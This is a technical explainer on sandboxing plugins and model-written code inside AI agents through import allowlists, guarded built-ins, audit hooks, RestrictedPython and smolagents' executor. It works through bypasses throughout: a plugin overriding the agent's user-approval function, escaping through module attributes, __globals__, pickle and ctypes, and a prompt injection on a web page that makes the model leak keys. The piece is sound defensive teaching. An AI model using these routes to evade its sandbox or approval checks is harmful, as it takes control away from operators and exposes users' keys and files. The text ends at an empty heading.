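# Sandboxing AI agent plugins by restricting imports and hiding agent internals

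## What a plugin can do inside an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by using tools. The model picks an action, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task ends. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The agent fetches the forecast from a weather service and writes the numbers to a file. To do such tasks, an agent needs keys for the model provider, passwords or tokens for the user's accounts, and access to local files. It also commonly runs plugins.

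A plugin is code that extends an agent and that the agent's operators did not write, including code the agent's own model writes during a task. The host is the program that loads and runs the plugin, usually the agent itself. Sandboxing means running the plugin with less power than the host has. One way to do this is to run the plugin inside the host, let it import only approved modules, and hide the agent's internals from it: the keys, prompts, memory, other plugins and the sandbox's own checks. Whether this can work depends on what code can do once it runs inside another program.

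### A currency converter

Take a small plugin that converts money from one currency to another. In Python, a language common in agent software, its core fits in a few lines:

```python
import json
from decimal import Decimal

def convert(amount, source, target):
    reply = fetch_rates(source)      # text from an exchange-rate service
    rates = json.loads(reply, parse_float=Decimal)
    return Decimal(amount) * rates[target]
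```

A program called the interpreter runs Python code by reading it and carrying out its instructions. The first two lines are imports, which are instructions that load modules. A module is a unit of code, usually one file, that provides functions and data to other code. The `json` module converts the service's reply from JSON, a common text format, into values that Python can use. The `decimal` module does exact decimal arithmetic, which matters for money because a computer's usual format for fractions cannot represent a number like 0.1 exactly.

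The first time a program imports a module, the interpreter finds the file and runs it from top to bottom. The host loads the plugin by importing it as a module, so any harmful line its author placed outside the `convert` function runs during the import, before anything calls `convert`.

The interpreter and everything it has loaded make up a process, which is a running program that has its own memory and runs under a user account. A process cannot operate the disk or the network card directly. It has to send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

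Hardware enforces this. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes the arrangement in its simplest form. The processor keeps one bit that marks a privileged state, and only the supervisor (today's kernel) runs with the bit on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only through an instruction that, in the same step, hands control to the supervisor at a planned entry point, so the program never runs its own instructions with the privilege. A separate register holds the range of memory the program may use, and the hardware checks every memory reference against it.

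These barriers stand around the process. There is no equivalent inside it, between the agent and a plugin that the agent has imported.

### What the plugin inherits

Suppose the converter's author adds the line `open("notes.txt")`. Python's built-in `open` function needs no import. The interpreter turns the line into a system call, and the kernel checks whether the account running the process may read that file. The system call doesn't identify the module it came from, so the kernel gives the converter the same access as the agent. If the agent runs under its user's normal account, the converter can read the user's documents and photographs.

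The converter also has the agent's network access, so if the agent can reach a mail server or a machine on the office network, the converter can too.

Environment variables are named text values that a process receives when it starts. Operators often store keys in them to keep the keys out of the program's source code. In Python, code can read all of them with `import os` and `os.environ`, and one more line could send them to an outside server.

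A plugin can also read and change what the agent holds in memory. The interpreter keeps a table of every module it has loaded, and any code in the process can look things up in it. Through that table, the converter could find the agent's own modules and read the conversation, or a key that the agent had deliberately kept out of environment variables. It could also replace the agent's "ask the user first" function with one that always returns yes, which would remove the approval step for everything the agent does afterwards.

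Finally, the converter can start other programs, including a shell, which runs typed commands. A new program runs under the same account and by default gets a copy of the environment variables. It also runs outside the Python interpreter, so a sandbox's checks in Python don't apply to it. The ability to start programs therefore gives the converter about as much power as its other abilities combined.

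### Ambient authority and least privilege

The converter has all this power only because it runs in the agent's process, not because anyone decided to grant it. This is called ambient authority. The term comes from *Capability Myths Demolished*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, which defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens only for people who are allowed through. Opening a file on a Unix system works this way. The program names the file without presenting a credential, and the system allows or refuses the request.

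The paper also explains why operating systems tend to assign permissions so coarsely. A list of who may use a file has to name its subjects, and someone has to keep the list current. That is manageable for user accounts but unworkable for subjects that appear and disappear by the minute. In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no system built on such lists that treated individual processes as separate subjects, and a plugin is a smaller unit than a process.

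This conflicts with the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, they wrote, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. If a key leaks from an agent with thirty plugins in its process, an investigator has to consider all thirty plugins and the agent itself.

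The currency converter takes an amount and two currency codes and returns a number. It needs only decimal arithmetic, JSON parsing and access to one exchange-rate service. It doesn't need the shell, the user's files, the agent's keys or the conversation.

Access to one exchange-rate service is a much smaller grant than access to the whole network, but it still lets the converter send data out. If the converter could read the conversation, it could include a sentence from it in a request for the dollar rate. Saltzer and Schroeder list this problem in their glossary under "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. Because the converter needs its connection, the practical solution is to prevent it from reading the conversation.

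An import allowlist lists the modules a plugin may load and blocks all others. It is meant to limit the converter's actual powers to that short list. How well it has to work depends on where the code came from.

### Careless authors, malicious authors and steered models

A careless author can do harm by mistake. Suppose the converter saves each day's rates in a file named after the currency, and one day the "currency" it receives is a string of dots and slashes that leads out of the folder. The plugin then overwrites something else. OpenClaw, the project behind an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, describes this family of bugs in a post about its security plans: code is supposed to write inside one folder, but a link, an absolute path or a carelessly joined file name takes it into another. The project's remedy is a shared library of file functions that block access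 outside the folder they were given. This is a good remedy for careless authors, who will use the library willingly. OpenClaw also warns that the library is not a sandbox, because a plugin with permission to run shell commands can still run them.

A malicious author will not use the library. Pirch and colleagues cite VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills for OpenClaw-like agents in February 2026. A skill is a set of written instructions for the model, sometimes bundled with programs. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, a malicious skill could send data out, run system commands, or read credentials. The Alliance also describes a scanner that searches a skill line by line for suspicious patterns, such as code that both reads environment variables and uses the network. Scanning catches low-effort attacks, but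 a malicious author can download the scanner or the sandbox and rewrite the plugin until it passes.

An attacker may not need to write any code if the agent lets its model write a short program for the task at hand and then runs it, as many agents do. The model also reads web pages, emails and documents, some of which may contain instructions planted by a stranger. Getting a model to follow such instructions is called prompt injection. Suppose a user asks for the prices on a hotel's web page in euros, and the page contains a hidden line saying that any request for exchange rates must include the contents of the environment variables. If the model follows this instruction, the conversion code it writes will leak the keys stored in those variables, and the code may well run before anyone has looked at it.

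Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent learns how to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation, so outside text has to be able to change what the agent does. Telling the model to ignore everything it reads would therefore not work. They compare this to loading plugins in browsers and code editors, where developers have usually added a second security boundary between the trusted core and the newly loaded code, with permissions or a sandbox to limit what that code can do.

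They also point out that code written by a model, unlike the currency converter, has no fixed job, so nobody can work out its least set of privileges once and for all. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, and then to summarize the same issue. The comment needs permission to write in one box, which the summary does not need. Nobody can know the right permissions before the user has stated the task, and by the second request the agent's working text may already contain something hostile.

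A sandbox needs very different protections for these cases. A rule that stops every careless author may not stop any malicious ones, because they will look for a way around it. Most model-written code is merely careless, but when an injection succeeds, the code serves whoever planted the text. A host that runs model-written code after the model has read untrusted pages therefore has to plan for the malicious case.

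### The trust that OpenClaw gives to plugins

OpenClaw is a useful case because it is popular and its documentation is blunt. It appeared in November 2025, and by May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, according to Pirch and colleagues. They also counted more than 100 published vulnerabilities in it, five of them critical. Its central process, the Gateway, connects the model to chat services, tools and plugins.

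According to OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, native plugins run unsandboxed in the Gateway's process and share a trust boundary with the core code. A bug in a plugin can crash the Gateway, and a malicious plugin can execute arbitrary code inside it. Under the project's security policy, OpenClaw therefore expects that plugins may read environment variables and files or run commands on the host machine. Researchers reporting a security flaw have to show that something crossed a trust boundary, and an installed plugin is already inside it. GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026), an entry in a public advisory database, records the same position for plugins that run commands through OpenClaw's own interface.

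OpenClaw instead lets operators control which plugins get in. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises operators to list the plugins they allow, fix exact versions and read the code before enabling it. An operator can also supply a command that returns "allow", "warn" or "block" for each installation. OpenClaw has no built-in blocking of dangerous code during installation. The list of allowed plugins works by name, and OpenClaw cautions that a name on the list does not verify where the code came from.

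The product's sandbox is for the agent's tools. An operator can run them in a container, a walled-off environment on the same machine, but the Gateway and its plugins stay outside. Putting the whole Gateway in a container protects the rest of the machine, but the plugins still share the Gateway's memory and keys.

The model gets much less trust. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* tells operators to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit what that can achieve. An advisory in the vulnerability database OSV likewise rates a flaw in the guard on the agent's settings as high severity because the model "is not a trusted principal" and the guard is the boundary between the model and the operator.

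OpenClaw treats a currency converter installed as a native plugin as trusted. If the converter copied every key in the Gateway's environment, it would not break any boundary that OpenClaw claims to enforce. The user's only real chance to prevent this would have been to not install the plugin.

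## How an import allowlist works

OpenClaw's users can either install a native plugin or leave it out. An import allowlist lets a host load the plugin but block modules that give it access to files, programs and the network. To do that, the host has to intercept Python's import process, and each place it can do this leaves different gaps.

### One import, step by step

If the currency converter runs `import json`, Python searches for the module and then binds the result to a name in the converter's code, according to *The import system* in Python's documentation.

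The interpreter begins the search by calling the built-in function `__import__` with the text "json". (Double underscores mark names that belong to Python's own machinery.) The function first checks `sys.modules`, the table of loaded modules through which a plugin can find the agent's own code. If the table has an entry for "json", the search stops, and the interpreter reads no file and runs no new code.

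Otherwise the interpreter goes through `sys.meta_path`, a list of finders, which are objects that each locate modules in one way. Python comes with three: one for modules built into the interpreter, one for "frozen" modules whose compiled code ships inside it, and one that searches folders and zip files. The interpreter calls each finder's `find_spec` method in turn until one returns a spec, a record that includes the module's loader. A finder that cannot locate the module returns `None`, and if they all do, the import fails.

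The interpreter then creates an empty module object, adds it to `sys.modules`, and has the loader run the module's code, which fills the object with functions and data. The interpreter adds the entry before the code runs because a module may import itself indirectly, and Python could otherwise load it over and over. Finally, the import statement binds the object to the name `json` in the plugin.

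Python imports a dotted name one level at a time. For `email.mime.text`, it imports `email`, then `email.mime`, then `email.mime.text`, and runs each package's code along the way.

Loading a module runs its code, so the loader has to check the module's name first. CleverThis' *fix(security): harden plugin entry point loading* describes an agent framework that loaded every plugin it discovered before comparing the module's name with a list of permitted prefixes. A malicious plugin had therefore already run by the time the framework rejected it. The fix reads the module's name from the plugin's registration text and checks it before loading the plugin.

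### Where a sandbox can intervene

A host can start by scanning a plugin's source before any of it runs. The scanner parses the file into a syntax tree, a structured form of the program in which every import statement is a separate node, and compares the imported module names with a list of allowed modules. kodeagent, a library for agents that write and run code, does this with a default allowlist of five modules: `ast`, `operator`, `re`, `time` and `random`.

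A scan can miss an import if the program builds the module's name while it runs. For example, `__import__("o" + "s")` loads `os` without containing an import statement or the name "os". A scanner can flag the call to `__import__`, but a program can disguise that call in many ways too. FreeSDN's *Packaging & Publishing*, part of the manual for a network-management platform, describes a scanner that reports forbidden imports and calls to functions such as `eval` and `open` but cannot catch obfuscated patterns.

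Some scanners therefore treat a disguised import as a warning sign. Cisco AI Defense's *Plugin scanner* inspects OpenClaw plugins, which are written in JavaScript or TypeScript, and flags any call to `require`, a JavaScript import function, if the program computes the module name. kodeagent looks for obfuscation after its allowlist check and then has a language model review the code. Because legitimate programs also compute module names, a person or another program has to judge whatever either approach flags.

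A host can also replace `__import__` with a function of its own. The replacement receives the finished name, so it sees "os" even if the plugin builds the name from "o" + "s". The host can do this for the plugin alone, because Python lets each module have its own set of built-in functions, and the import statement uses the `__import__` in the importing module's set. The agent's modules keep the ordinary one. The Python developer Brett Cannon explains in *_find_and_load_unlocked doesn't always use __import__* that the import instruction looks only among the built-ins, so a plugin cannot get round the replacement by defining its own function called `__import__`.

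Replacing `__import__` affects the import statement but not `importlib.import_module`, according to Python's documentation. That function also imports modules, but it uses its own code. A host that relies on the replacement must therefore prevent plugins from accessing `importlib`.

The host puts its own finder at the front of `sys.meta_path`, where it raises an error when it receives a forbidden module name. Both `import os` and `importlib.import_module("os")` go through `sys.meta_path`.

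Python calls the finder only if `sys.modules` has no entry for the requested module. Python normally loads `os` during its own startup, so in a running agent an import of `os` would return the loaded module without calling the finder. The host must first either remove the entry, so that the finder is called, or set it to `None`, so that the import fails immediately.

Either change affects the whole process. A finder receives a module name, a search path and sometimes an existing module, but nothing that identifies the importing code. While the entry for `os` is missing, `import os` will also fail in the agent's other threads, unless the host has written its finder to tell threads apart. The table and the list of finders are also ordinary Python objects that code can change, so a plugin that gets hold of the `sys` module can remove the host's finder from the list.

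### Why built-in functions need their own list

A plugin can call `open` without importing anything, so even a perfect import check would leave the user's files exposed. `eval` and `exec` run text as code, so a plugin can assemble a program from harmless-looking pieces after a scanner has finished. `compile` prepares such text for running. `globals` returns the table of names in the current module, where a plugin may find objects the host did not intend to expose.

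Hosts give the plugin a reduced set of built-ins. RestrictedPython is a package that compiles untrusted Python with extra checks. Its manual, *Policies & builtins*, recommends cutting the set down until nothing in it helps code bypass the other restrictions. The package includes a ready-made "safe" set as a starting point.

Plex, a media server, built its plug-in system on RestrictedPython, and Plex Plugin Docs' *Sandbox & Code Execution* lists whether each built-in function is available. Plug-ins can use `len`, `round` and `sorted`. They cannot use `open` because Plex does not permit direct input and output, `compile` because it can produce new code, or `globals` because it gives uncontrolled access to names. `sum`, `any` and `all` are harmless but also unavailable, and the only reason given is that neither RestrictedPython nor Plex had put them on the list of allowed functions.

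If an allowlist leaves out a harmless function, the plugin's author has to write a few extra lines of code, but if a blocklist leaves out a dangerous one, an attacker can use it.

### Allowlists and blocklists

An import blocklist names the modules that a plugin may not load and permits everything else. It is convenient because most modules are harmless, most plugins work without changes, and nobody has to approve each new dependency. However, the list's author has to recognise every dangerous module, including those that do not exist yet.

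Python's standard library alone is large. Galindo Salgado, Méndez Bravo and colleagues (2025) loaded 278 of its top-level modules when they measured import times for *PEP 810*, a proposal to change how Python imports modules. The number also changes. Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, has a new package called `profiling` that can attach to a running Python process and record which functions it is executing. A plugin can import `profiling` under a blocklist written in September, because the list has no entry for it, but under an allowlist written that month it can't do so until somebody adds the package.

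FreeSDN publishes a blocklist in full, which makes it possible to see how much such a list has to cover. The platform manages networks, cameras, firewalls and similar equipment, and has an AI assistant. According to FreeSDN's *Plugins Overview*, plugins are Python packages that run in the same process as the platform's core and can add tools to the assistant. The list in FreeSDN's *Plugin Security Model* has 45 entries in ten categories:

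| Category | Blocked modules | What they offer a plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and files | `os`, `sys`, `shutil`, `pathlib`, `io`, `tempfile`, `tokenize`, `linecache` | Files, environment variables, the table of loaded modules |
| Processes | `subprocess`, `asyncio.subprocess`, `_subprocess` | Starting other programs |
| Network | `socket`, `_socket`, `http.*`, `urllib.*`, `webbrowser` | Sending and receiving data |
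| Dynamic loading | `importlib.*`, `pkgutil`, `imp`, `runpy`, `compileall`, `codeop`, `code` | Other ways to load or run code |
| Native code | `ctypes`, `_ctypes`, `cffi` | Direct calls to C functions |
| Serialization | `pickle`, `_pickle`, `marshal`, `shelve` | Functions and code hidden in data |
| Concurrency | `multiprocessing`, `threading` | New processes, and code that keeps running after the plugin has loaded |
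| System primitives | `signal`, `resource`, `pwd`, `grp`, `pty`, `tty`, `termios`, `sysconfig`, `site` | Account details, terminals, process limits |
| Introspection | `inspect`, `gc` | Objects that nobody gave the plugin |
| Other | `atexit`, `builtins` | Code that runs at shutdown, and the original built-in functions |

Most of the entries other than `os` and `subprocess` are blocked because they, too, can give a plugin access to files or programs. `importlib` can load `os` using a name that the plugin computes. `linecache` is meant for showing lines of source code in error messages, but it returns lines from any text file that the process can read.

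Native code is a more serious problem. Python's file and network functions end in calls to C functions, and `ctypes` lets Python code call those C functions directly. The manual page *Native Imports Guard* for Hermetic, a tool that restricts Python programs, describes this bypass as trivial because a few lines of code using `ctypes` can skip every check that Hermetic makes in Python. Hermetic blocks modules such as `ctypes` by name and replaces the loader with a version that will not load compiled extension modules. It cannot remove extensions that the process loaded earlier, such as the numerical library `numpy`, because their C code is already in memory.

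`pickle` turns Python objects into bytes and back. The bytes can name a module and a function, and when `pickle` rebuilds the objects, it imports the module and calls the function. A plugin with access to `pickle` could therefore use bytes that name `os` to import it without an `os` import statement in the plugin's source.

Introspection modules let a plugin get other modules without importing them. For example, `gc`, the interface to Python's garbage collector, can list the objects that the collector tracks, including the agent's. The plugin can use these objects to reach modules, open connections and keys.

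The published list is incomplete even with 45 entries. FreeSDN itself notes that `traceback` is missing. The list also includes `os` but not `posix`, the built-in module that provides most of the functions in `os` on Linux and macOS.

### A block that ends when loading ends

FreeSDN enforces the list with an import finder that refuses modules that aren't on it. Before running the plugin's file, FreeSDN installs the finder and removes the blocked modules from `sys.modules`. It puts them back after the file finishes running. It also gives the plugin a reduced set of built-ins that leaves out `open`, `eval`, `exec` and `compile` and includes a version of `__import__` that checks imports.

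The finder therefore offers protection only while a plugin loads. In FreeSDN's installation sequence, the platform loads the plugin under the block, then calls its `on_install` method, and later starts it for each organisation that uses it. Everything the plugin does for its users happens after the block has ended. FreeSDN acknowledges that a plugin can then read `os.environ`, although `os` is on the list, and can reach the host's files if it defers its file operations until then. A plugin can also use the network through a third-party library that the platform loaded earlier, because the library has kept its own reference to `socket`.

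FreeSDN describes the block as a hygiene layer within a "cooperative trusted-author model", not as a sandbox. It allows only its highest class of administrator to install plugins, and tells them to read the source first. A malicious author can get around the block by delaying an import by a few milliseconds, but the block still helps honest authors. One who writes `import os` at the top of a file gets an error and finds out about the platform's own functions, which check permissions.

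Python 3.15 makes such delays ordinary by introducing lazy imports, which programs use to start faster. When a file contains `lazy import os`, Python calls a function named `__lazy_import__` instead of `__import__` and binds the name to a placeholder. It loads the module when the program first uses the name. Galindo Salgado and colleagues specify that the real import uses the finders and `__import__` function in place at that time, so a finder that the host has since removed has no effect. A plugin can also make plain `import` statements lazy by setting a variable called `__lazy_modules__`.

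A host can install a filter that stops Python from deferring imports, so that a load-time check covers them again. Keeping the check in place for as long as the plugin runs is better, because it also covers import statements inside a function, which Python executes on each call.

### The four modules of Plex

Plex's default allowlist contains `re`, `string`, `datetime` and `time`. These modules handle text patterns, strings, dates and times, and none is designed to access files or the network.

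Plex enforces the allowlist by replacing Python's `__import__` function. The replacement first looks in the plug-in's own folder for a file with the requested module's name. If it finds one, it compiles the file under the same restrictions as the rest of the plug-in, so developers can split their code into several files without gaining extra privileges. It uses Python's normal import only if there is no such file.

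A policy setting determines how strict the allowlist is. Under the Cloud policy, a plug-in may import only its own files and the four modules. The Standard policy, which most plug-ins use, also permits imports from the standard library, so the short list hardly limits them. The Elevated policy lets a plug-in add module names to the list and ship native libraries. The plug-in's author selects Elevated and names the extra modules in a settings file, so unless somebody reviews that file, the author can extend the list that is meant to restrict them.

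### An allowlist for the currency converter

The currency converter imports `json` and `decimal`. It calls no built-in functions of its own. Its connection to the exchange-rate service comes from `fetch_rates`, a host function, which means that the host lends it to the plugin and that it runs outside the sandbox with the host's authority. The host's side of the arrangement could look like this:

```python
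import builtins

ALLOWED = {"json", "decimal"}

def checked_import(name, globals=None, locals=None, fromlist=(), level=0):
    if level != 0 or name not in ALLOWED:
        raise ImportError(f"this plugin may not import {name}")
    return builtins.__import__(name, globals, locals, fromlist, level)

namespace = {
    "__builtins__": {"__import__": checked_import},
    "fetch_rates": fetch_rates,
}
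exec(source, namespace)      # source holds the text of the plugin
```

The host runs the plugin's source code with `exec`, which it does not give to the plugin. The `level` argument is above zero for relative imports, which start from the importing file's own package. The converter does not need relative imports.

When the plugin runs `from decimal import Decimal`, the interpreter looks up `__import__` in the plugin's built-ins and finds `checked_import`. This function confirms that "decimal" is in the set and calls Python's real `__import__`. If the agent has already imported `decimal`, the module comes from `sys.modules`. If not, the first two finders return `None`, the third finds `decimal.py` on disk, and the loader runs it. The import statement then takes `Decimal` from the module and binds it in the plugin.

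Suppose a malicious version of the plugin contains `import os`. The interpreter calls `checked_import` with "os", which is not in the set, so the function raises an error. This happens before the search reaches `sys.modules`, so the import fails even though `os` has been loaded since startup. The import also fails if it is inside `convert` and runs a week later, because `convert` keeps the built-ins it had when it was defined. A call to `open("notes.txt")` fails too, because the plugin has no built-in named `open`.

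Checking only the module name can miss submodules. For `from json import tool`, Python passes "json" to `__import__` as the module name and "tool" separately in `fromlist`, then loads the submodule `json.tool`, which is not on the allowlist. FreeSDN's version of `__import__` also checks the names in `fromlist`, so it can refuse `from asyncio import subprocess`.

### What an allowed module brings along

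The file `decimal.py` does little except import `_decimal`, a compiled module that does the arithmetic. The import succeeds even though `_decimal` is not on the converter's allowlist, because `decimal.py` is trusted code with the ordinary built-ins, so its import statements never call `checked_import`. This exemption is necessary because the host would otherwise have to list the private parts of every module it allowed, and many of those parts need `sys` or `os`.

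But an imported module becomes an attribute of the module that imported it, and the plugin can read attributes. `json` imports `codecs`, which handles text encodings, and `codecs` imports `sys`. After the single permitted import of `json`, the converter can therefore use `json.codecs.sys` to get the real `sys` module, which has a table of every module the agent has loaded. To prevent this, the sandbox must check attribute access as well as imports.

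Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* covers smolagents, an agent library in which the model writes its actions as Python code. The library runs this code in its own interpreter, which refuses any import the developer has not authorised. Hugging Face warns that even harmless-looking packages such as `random` can give access to harmful submodules. In Python's source, `random` imports `os`. Kodeagent permits `random` by default, along with four other modules, so the safety of that list depends on kodeagent's other checks.

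A process-wide finder like FreeSDN's behaves differently, because the result depends on which modules have already loaded. If a plugin is the first code to import `random`, the finder blocks `random` from importing `os`, and the harmless import fails. If the platform has already imported `random`, the plugin gets the module from the table with its reference to `os` intact.

Some allowed modules are risky even without hidden imports. Hugging Face gives the example of Pillow, an image-processing package that a developer might authorise so that a model can resize pictures. The model's code could then save thousands of images and fill the disk. Saving images is one of Pillow's normal functions, and an import list can only allow or refuse the whole package.

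### Why audit hooks are not a sandbox

Import checks examine how a plugin gets a capability. Python can also report when a plugin uses one, through the audit hooks that Dower (2018) proposed in *PEP 578* and that Python has included since version 3.8. An audit hook is a function that the interpreter calls when the program is about to do something sensitive, such as import a module, open a file, run text as code, connect to a network address or load a native library. The hook receives the event's name and details, and it can record them, raise an error to stop the operation, or end the process.

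Calling `open` produces an "open" event however the plugin obtained the function, so the hooks seem to address indirect routes such as `json.codecs.sys`. But Dower explained that they are not a sandbox. He wrote that every previous attempt to sandbox CPython, the standard interpreter, had failed because Python itself needs the functions that a sandbox must deny to a plugin. For example, Python cannot import modules from source without compiling text, and if any of that ability remains, there are too many indirect ways to reach it. Dower wanted to give defenders visibility, and he considered detection more important than early prevention, which tends to push attackers towards methods that are harder to notice.

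People built sandboxes with the hooks anyway. In March 2021, Python developer Victor Stinner (vstinner, 2021) reported that a hacking contest had used them for a challenge and that Python's security team had received several reports of flaws as a result. Stinner objected that audit events amount to a blocklist, which "cannot be safe or complete by design", because an attacker can use any operation that lacks an event. Christian Heimes (2021), who had judged Dower's proposal, agreed that the documentation should state this and added that hooks might not run late in the interpreter's shutdown.

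Dower (2022) added the warning the following year in *gh-87604*. It describes hooks as unsuitable for a sandbox and notes that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added from Python. Anyone who relies on hooks for security should at least add them from C before the interpreter starts, and remove or closely monitor modules like `ctypes` that can change arbitrary memory.

OrcaSlicer, a program that prepares models for 3D printing, adds its audit hook from C++, but the hook still provides only narrow protection. According to OrcaSlicer's *Plugin Audit Hook*, it stops plugins from opening files for writing outside permitted folders. It doesn't restrict reading, because Python has to read module files from disk during imports. It ignores every event except "open", so a plugin can delete or rename files, start programs and use the network. A plugin can also create new files anywhere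 with Python's "x" mode, because the hook checks only for "w", "a" and "+". The hook also fails if the plugin does its work in another thread, where the hook can't detect that a plugin is running. *Plugin Audit Hook* describes the hook as a low-risk first version and warns developers not to treat it as a hardened sandbox.

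## Guarding objects as well as imports

A plugin's authority includes the modules it can import and everything it can reach from the objects it already holds. Python objects refer to other objects, and code can follow most of those references by reading an attribute or looking up an item. The objects in a running program and the references between them make up its object graph, and `json.codecs.sys` is one path through it.

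A path can also start from something that isn't a module. The host lends the currency converter one function, `fetch_rates`, and this is enough:

```
fetch_rates           a host function, lent to the plugin
  -> __globals__      the table of names in the module that defines fetch_rates
       -> os          a module the plugin may not import
```

Every function written in Python has a `__globals__` attribute, which holds the module's names that the function needs when it runs. If the host defined `fetch_rates` in a file that also imports `os`, the expression `fetch_rates.__globals__["os"]` gives the converter the real `os` module. The expression contains no import, so `checked_import` never runs. Checkmarx, a software security company, says that limiting the variables untrusted code can use is good practice but insufficient, because Python has many ways to get from one object to another.

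Python has many holes that a sandbox must plug, including `__dict__` and `__globals__`. People underestimated this early on. The 1994 message *Re: Safe-Python?* suggested that a sandbox could do without a guard function if it controlled imports and built-in functions and plugged "a few specific holes like `__dict__`".

A guard is a check that the sandbox runs before a plugin reads an attribute, writes a value or calls a function. RestrictedPython adds guards by rewriting the plugin's source code. In smolagents, the LocalPythonExecutor component carries out the plugin's operations itself and checks them as it goes.

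### How RestrictedPython rewrites a plugin

RestrictedPython comes from Zope, a web application server whose users could add Python scripts through a browser. Python's `compile` function turns source code into bytecode, the instructions that the interpreter executes. RestrictedPython offers a replacement, `compile_restricted`, which parses the source into a syntax tree and checks each node, then keeps it, rewrites it or reports an error. The result is ordinary bytecode, which the host runs with `exec`.

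Suppose the converter keeps a running total:

```python
report.total = report.total + rates["USD"]
```

After rewriting, the line is equivalent to this:

```python
_write_(report).total = _getattr_(report, "total") + _getitem_(rates, "USD")
```

To read `report.total`, the interpreter calls `_getattr_` with the object and the attribute's name instead of reading the attribute directly. `_getattr_` either returns the attribute or raises an error. `_getitem_` does the same for items. `_write_` receives the object that the plugin is about to change and returns it if the plugin may change it.

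RestrictedPython's compiler also rejects any attribute name that starts with an underscore, so a plugin containing `fetch_rates.__globals__` fails before it runs. The same rule applies to variable names, because a plugin could otherwise replace the guard by defining its own `_getattr_`. Until version 8.3.0, the rule did not cover one kind of function argument, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026). RestrictedPython also forbids `from module import *`, because the statement could bring in underscore names that override the protected ones.

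### What the host still has to write

Rewriting the code only ensures that the guards run. RestrictedPython is, by its own description, "raw material" and leaves the policy to the host. The host has to supply the guards `_getattr_`, `_getitem_` and `_write_`, as well as a function to handle printed output, the import check and the reduced set of built-ins. According to its SVN log, Zope also has guards for loops and for in-place operations such as `+=`.

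If the host forgets a guard, the rewritten code calls a function that doesn't exist and stops with an error. A weak guard is more dangerous because everything appears to work. A printing example in RestrictedPython's manual sets `_getattr_` to Python's ordinary `getattr`, which returns any attribute the plugin requests. A host that copied this line would have only the compiler's checks on attribute names.

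The package has included a default attribute guard since Howitz (2017) added one. It refuses names that start with an underscore and the `format` method of strings. But neither `codecs` nor `sys` starts with an underscore, so the default guard lets the converter follow `json.codecs.sys` to the end. The host needs something stricter, such as:

```python
def guarded_getattr(obj, name):
    value = safer_getattr(obj, name)        # RestrictedPython's default guard
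    if isinstance(value, ModuleType) and value.__name__ not in ALLOWED:
        raise AttributeError(f"this plugin may not use {value.__name__}")
    return value
```

This guard stops the path at `codecs`, a module that isn't on the converter's allowlist. It would still miss a dangerous function that an allowed module had imported directly, for example with `from os import system`, because the value is then a function, not a module.

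django-moo's *Verb Sandbox Security Reference* shows how much a full policy can involve. django-moo is a server for text-based online worlds whose users write small programs, and it runs those programs through RestrictedPython. Its attribute guard includes a module check like the one above. It also needs a second guard with the same rules for the built-in `getattr`, because RestrictedPython rewrites `obj.name` but not `getattr(obj, "name")`.

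Most of its other rules concern the server's own objects. For example, programs can query the database only through a list of approved methods, because bulk operations such as `update()` and `delete()` go straight to the database and skip the permission checks. A program can still get some database objects indirectly, so django-moo checks permissions again when the program tries to save or delete them. A general-purpose package could not have supplied these rules, because they depend on what the application's objects do.

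Guards can also do most of what an import list does. safepyrun, a package from the company Answer.AI for running model-written Python, builds on RestrictedPython but lets `import` work normally. According to its documentation page *safepython*, code that imports `subprocess` and calls `subprocess.run` gets a permission error. Users approve individual methods, such as `head` and `describe` on the pandas library's data tables, and can limit writing to certain folders. If `/tmp` is the only permitted folder, model-written code can save a chart there but can't write to `/etc`. It can still read `/etc/passwd`, because the limit covers only writing.

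### How LocalPythonExecutor runs a plugin

LocalPythonExecutor also starts by parsing the source into a syntax tree, but it never compiles the tree. It walks through the nodes and does what each one requires. Take the last line of the converter:

```python
return Decimal(amount) * rates[target]
```

Inside the return statement, the executor finds a multiplication. The left operand is a call, so the executor looks up `Decimal` and `amount` in its own table of variables and calls `Decimal` with `amount`. For the right operand, it looks up `rates` and `target` and fetches `rates[target]`. It then multiplies the two results and returns the product. smolagents' developers wrote the Python code for each of these steps and can add a check to any of them.

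The host therefore doesn't have to write guard functions. It supplies a list of additional imports and any functions the code may call. A 2025 version of Hugging Face's guide shows 11 modules authorised by default, including `math`, `re`, `datetime` and `random`.

The executor checks attribute names and refuses those with two underscores at each end, such as `__globals__`. This check was incomplete before version 1.21.0, according to JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001434277* (2025). The executor also checks results. In Hugging Face's example, the model's code imports `random`, an allowed import, and then tries to run a shell command with `random._os.system`. The name `_os` passes the name check because it has only one underscore, but its value is the `os` module, so the executor stops with the message "Forbidden access to module: os".

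Checking results catches paths that nobody anticipated, because it doesn't require a list of which attributes of which modules lead to `os`. The check has to run at every step, though. Miggo's *CVE 2025 5120* explains that smolagents once checked only the final value of an expression, so code could use a forbidden module along the way and return a harmless list. The executor now checks what each function call returns.

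Walking the tree also lets the executor stop a `while` loop after one million passes and limit the total number of operations. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* also lists a limit of 50,000 characters on printed output and a default time limit of 30 seconds. RestrictedPython has no equivalent, so a plugin containing `while True: pass` runs until the host stops it by other means. The executor counts only the operations it performs itself, so it counts `sum(range(10**12))` as a couple of function calls, even though Python's compiled code adds up a trillion numbers.

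### Where each approach can fail

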